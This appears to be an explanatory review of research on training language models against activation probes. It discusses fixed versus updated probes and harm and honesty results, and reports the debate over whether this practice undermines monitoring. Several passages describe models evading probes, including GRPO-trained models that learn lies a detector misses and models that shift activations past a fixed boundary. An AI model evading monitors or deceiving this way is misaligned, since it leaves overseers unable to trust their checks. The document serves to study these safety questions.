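Developers sometimes use a probe to train a model as well as to test it, penalising the model whenever the probe detects, say, harmful content in its activations. The model can then lower the penalty by behaving better, or by representing the same behaviour in a way that the probe misses. The same two explanations are possible when a model improves on CRAFT's latent reward or Mosafer's penalty on the Jacobian lens.

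Researchers can't tell from the probe's own score whether training removed the behaviour or only hid it from the probe, so they need two other measurements. They judge the behaviour from the model's outputs, using something other than the probe, and they measure the accuracy of a new probe fitted to the model's activations after training.

| | Fresh probe detects the property | Fresh probe fails |
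|---|---|---|
| Behaviour improves | Training worked, and monitoring is still possible | Training worked, but the model is harder to monitor |
| Behaviour persists | The model evades only the old probe | The model evades new probes of this kind too |

### Why a fixed probe fails

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes as the only signal of which behaviour is unwanted. At each step, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the probes score the activation at every token of those answers, and gradient descent changes the weights to lower the scores. With $K$ probes at one layer, the loss is

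$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta\big), \qquad z_k(h) = w_k^{\top}\phi(h) + b_k.$$

$T$ is the set of answer tokens, and a positive $z_k$ means that probe $k$ detects the unwanted property. The first term reaches zero once every score is $-1$ or lower. The second term penalises departures from the original model's predictions on harmless conversations. A linear probe uses the activation as it is, so $\phi(h) = h$, while a non-linear probe first passes it through a small trained layer. The main comparison is between one linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes. The set classifies an activation as safe only if none of the 16 detects harm.

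When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. Plots of the activations show that this happened because training had shifted the activations for harmful and harmless text together, until both lay on the safe side of the fixed boundary.

Suppose harmful text scores 2, which gives a loss of 3, and harmless text scores $-2$. If training lowers every score by 3, harmful text scores $-1$ and harmless text $-5$, and the loss on harmful text is zero. The scores are still 4 apart, so a new probe with a different offset separates the two kinds of text as well as before. The old probe's AUROC doesn't change, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. A high AUROC after training is therefore no evidence that the probe still catches harmful text at its original threshold.

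To prevent this, the researchers trained the probes further after every change to the model, using its current activations for the same labelled text. In the example, an update raises the offset by 3 and brings the loss on harmful text back to 3, so shifting all the activations together no longer lowers the loss. The model can still lower it by writing different text, or by making harmful and harmless text hard for the probes to tell apart.

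### Harmful answers with fixed and updated probes

The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has little safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the refusal direction. Both models comply with most harmful requests. The researchers fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers with safety labels, and trained each model for up to 50 steps.

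They then picked the step with the least harmful answers among those where the model kept at least 95% of its average performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The table gives StrongREJECT harm scores, from 0 to 1, on 40 other requests, and the AUROC of a fresh linear probe on held-out BeaverTails answers.

| Training | Mistral, harm | Mistral, fresh probe | Llama, harm | Llama, fresh probe |
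|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear probes, fixed | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

Updating the probes made a far larger difference than changing their number or shape. Fitting a new probe from scratch after every step worked about as well as continuing to train the old one. The individual scores are uncertain, since a second table in the paper gives 0.35 instead of 0.22 for the Llama model with one updated probe. But each run with updated probes still produced much less harm than the run with fixed probes of the same kind.

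The models also resisted attacks that were not part of their training. When an attacker wrote the start of the answer, harm scores with 16 updated probes were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.07 for Llama, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary, safety-trained Llama. But the attackers did not adapt their prompts to the probes, so the paper treats these results as a proof of concept.

### What the readable signal says about behaviour

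The paper concludes that its method preserves monitorability, because fresh probes remain nearly as accurate as before training. The same results also show that a readout can be only loosely connected to behaviour. For each kind of probe, the fresh probe's AUROC is almost the same in the fixed and updated runs, although one model gives harmful answers and the other mostly doesn't. An auditor could not tell the two models apart from the fresh probe's accuracy alone.

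This is less surprising because the researchers fitted and tested the fresh probes on labelled answers from a dataset, not on answers the trained model wrote. A high score shows that the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, but not which kind it would write.

One of the paper's examples raises further doubt about what the probe detects. After training, the Llama model answered a request about bombs with a dessert recipe, and a fresh probe scored the word "bomb" highest in that answer. The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe could equally be responding to alarming words, even in a recipe.

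In the fixed runs, the activations for harmful text ended up on the safe side of the original probe's boundary, but the models still gave harmful answers. Those answers therefore don't require activations on the unsafe side.

The updated runs are harder to interpret. The probes read layer 19, and the probe loss can change only the weights that affect that layer's activations. Those weights influence the output only through these activations, so changes in the activations very probably caused the fall in harm. But this doesn't show that changes along the direction the probe reads caused it, and the researchers report no intervention on that direction.

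During training, the updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90° from their starting directions. The paper attributes this to shifting representations, but probes can differ widely even on an unchanged model. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes on different samples of the same data and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between them (an angle of about 76°). Some of the rotation may therefore have occurred because many different directions can separate the classes, rather than because the model's representation of harm changed.

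### Safer models that rarely refuse

Training penalises harmful-looking activations but gives the model no examples of good responses. At the chosen steps, the models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They usually changed the subject to something harmless, pretended to comply without providing anything usable, or produced broken text. For example, one model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Broken text was especially common in Mistral.

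This complicates two of the paper's other safety results. The trained models refused at most 6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which the paper presents as evidence that training doesn't cause over-refusal. But a model that rarely refuses any prompt will also pass this test, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how often a model misreads harmless questions or answers them with nonsense.

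The researchers also tried to undo the training by removing refusal directions. This changed harm scores by between $-0.03$ and $+0.07$ in the models with updated probes, and raised the score from 0.09 to 0.76 in the ordinary Llama model. However, the removal procedure searches for the change that leaves the fewest refusals, and the models with updated probes almost never refused to begin with. The small changes in their scores are consistent with their safety not depending on a refusal direction, but don't show what it does depend on.

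Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised the harm score of the Llama model with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, but raised the ordinary Llama model's score only from 0.11 to 0.12. The paper suggests, but does not test, that further training overrides the small update that had made a harmful model safe. Fresh probes had read the signal about equally well in harmful and safe models all along, so a developer who relied on its readability would have had no warning.

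### Dishonesty in a larger model

The same paper applied updated probes to Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. The probes were trained on a dataset in which models follow instructions to deceive. The test was MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked plainly.

Training against one linear probe raised the share of honest answers from 47% to 63%. The share reached 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent. When a user demanded an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained model insisted that the animal was real.

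These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best training step using the same 100 MASK prompts they report results on. They also give honesty results only for updated probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether updating the probes was necessary here.

Newly trained probes for dishonesty had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the kind of data used to train them. On MASK, they scored 0.69 to 0.72, and a probe on the original model had scored at most 0.73. Training against the probe therefore improved honesty on a benchmark where the probe detects dishonesty poorly. The training may have changed a broader tendency that the probe captures only in part.

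### When the probe only labels the data

A probe can also guide training without appearing in the loss. Wehner and Fritz compared this with including it in the loss, using the base version of Gemma-3-1B. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with a penalty equal to a fixed probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity. The share of toxic responses rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. Another run without the penalty gave 40%, so the 3-point difference could easily be noise.

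In the other experiment, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and they used a probe to pick the most and least toxic for preference training with DPO. Toxic responses fell from 23% to 14% with one probe, to 15% with ten, and to 11% with a classifier that reads text instead. But fresh probes detected toxicity better in the models trained with probe labels (AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.992) than in the model trained with the classifier's labels (0.770).

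Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe detects, but this is doubtful because DPO's loss depends only on the text of the two responses, not on the probe's activations or the classifier's reasoning. Selecting pairs with the probe may instead have favoured those whose two responses the model already represented very differently. Each result comes from a single training run, and Wehner and Fritz say that they can't tell whether training removed toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the output.

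In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case where training rewards undetected lies. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, with 65,000 examples that each had a truthful and a deceptive response. A lie that their probe missed received a reward of 2, a truthful response received 1, and a lie that the probe caught received $-1$. These rewards represent reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless a detector flags it.

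When the probe detected fewer than about 70% of lies, training with GRPO, the algorithm used in CRAFT, produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. When the probe detected 95% of lies, the models lied in 8% of responses. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detection. A strong penalty for departing from an honest reference model also kept GRPO-trained models honest, even when the probe detected only about 70% of lies.

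A simple calculation shows that the GRPO models must have learned which lies would escape. If the probe catches a share $q$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe earns on average

$$2(1 - q) - q = 2 - 3q,$$

which exceeds the reward for truth only when $q$ is below one third. The models became deceptive at a much higher detection rate, so they were not lying indiscriminately. With the weakest penalty for departing from the reference model, every response followed one cautious template that began with "Initial reports suggest". DPO uses fixed pairs instead of the model's own responses, so it offers less opportunity to discover such wording.

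The model evaded the probe by changing the text of its responses. It could not do so by changing its own representations, because the probe was always run on the original model's activations for each response. The evasion was also incomplete, as many of the lies scored below the alarm threshold but well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

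Wehner and Fritz cite research by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning, but probes that use attention or take the maximum over tokens were harder to evade. In general, models can be made to keep a behaviour while its readout looks benign.

### Whether to train on internal readouts

Critics object most strongly that training against a probe removes an independent check. A probe that plays no part in training can reveal that the training went wrong. Once the model is trained against the probe, training selects for good readings, so a good reading is weaker evidence that the training worked. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a forum post, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that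 are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025.

Another post, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, compares the process to natural selection. Training for capability keeps producing new bad behaviours, training against the tools removes the ones they detect, and the undetected ones accumulate. The post proposes that companies evaluate a version of the model from before it was trained against the tools, and publish that version too. The tools would remain reliable for that version, but evaluating it can't reveal behaviours that first appear during later training.

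Supporters of training against probes reply that all training optimises an imperfect measure, including training on outputs. A model trained on its outputs can learn to write answers that only look honest, and a probe might detect a lie that no human reviewer would notice. If so, training that ignores the model's internals gives up useful information. Supporters also argue that a model that evades one probe doesn't necessarily evade all the others. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites its results with fresh probes as evidence against a blanket ban on the practice, and Wehner and Fritz found that fitting new probes after training usually restored most of the accuracy.

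The reply is convincing for harmful or toxic text, where anyone can read an answer and label it. It is weaker for deception, because training a new probe requires reliably labelled examples, which Smith and colleagues say researchers lack. A new probe trained on the old dataset may also miss the same cases as the old probe.

Updating probes during training has a drawback. The model can no longer evade the probe simply by shifting its activations past a fixed boundary, so training pushes it more strongly towards other ways of evading it, including making the property unreadable to any probe of that kind. The harmfulness experiments showed little sign of this over 50 steps, although some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted new probes from scratch at every step. Whether the property would remain readable after much longer training is an open question.

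Keeping some probes out of the loss protects them only if developers also keep them out of other decisions. If a team discards every model that fails a held-out probe, changes the training and tries again, it is also selecting for models that pass the probe. This selection pressure is much weaker than gradient descent, but it grows with each attempt.
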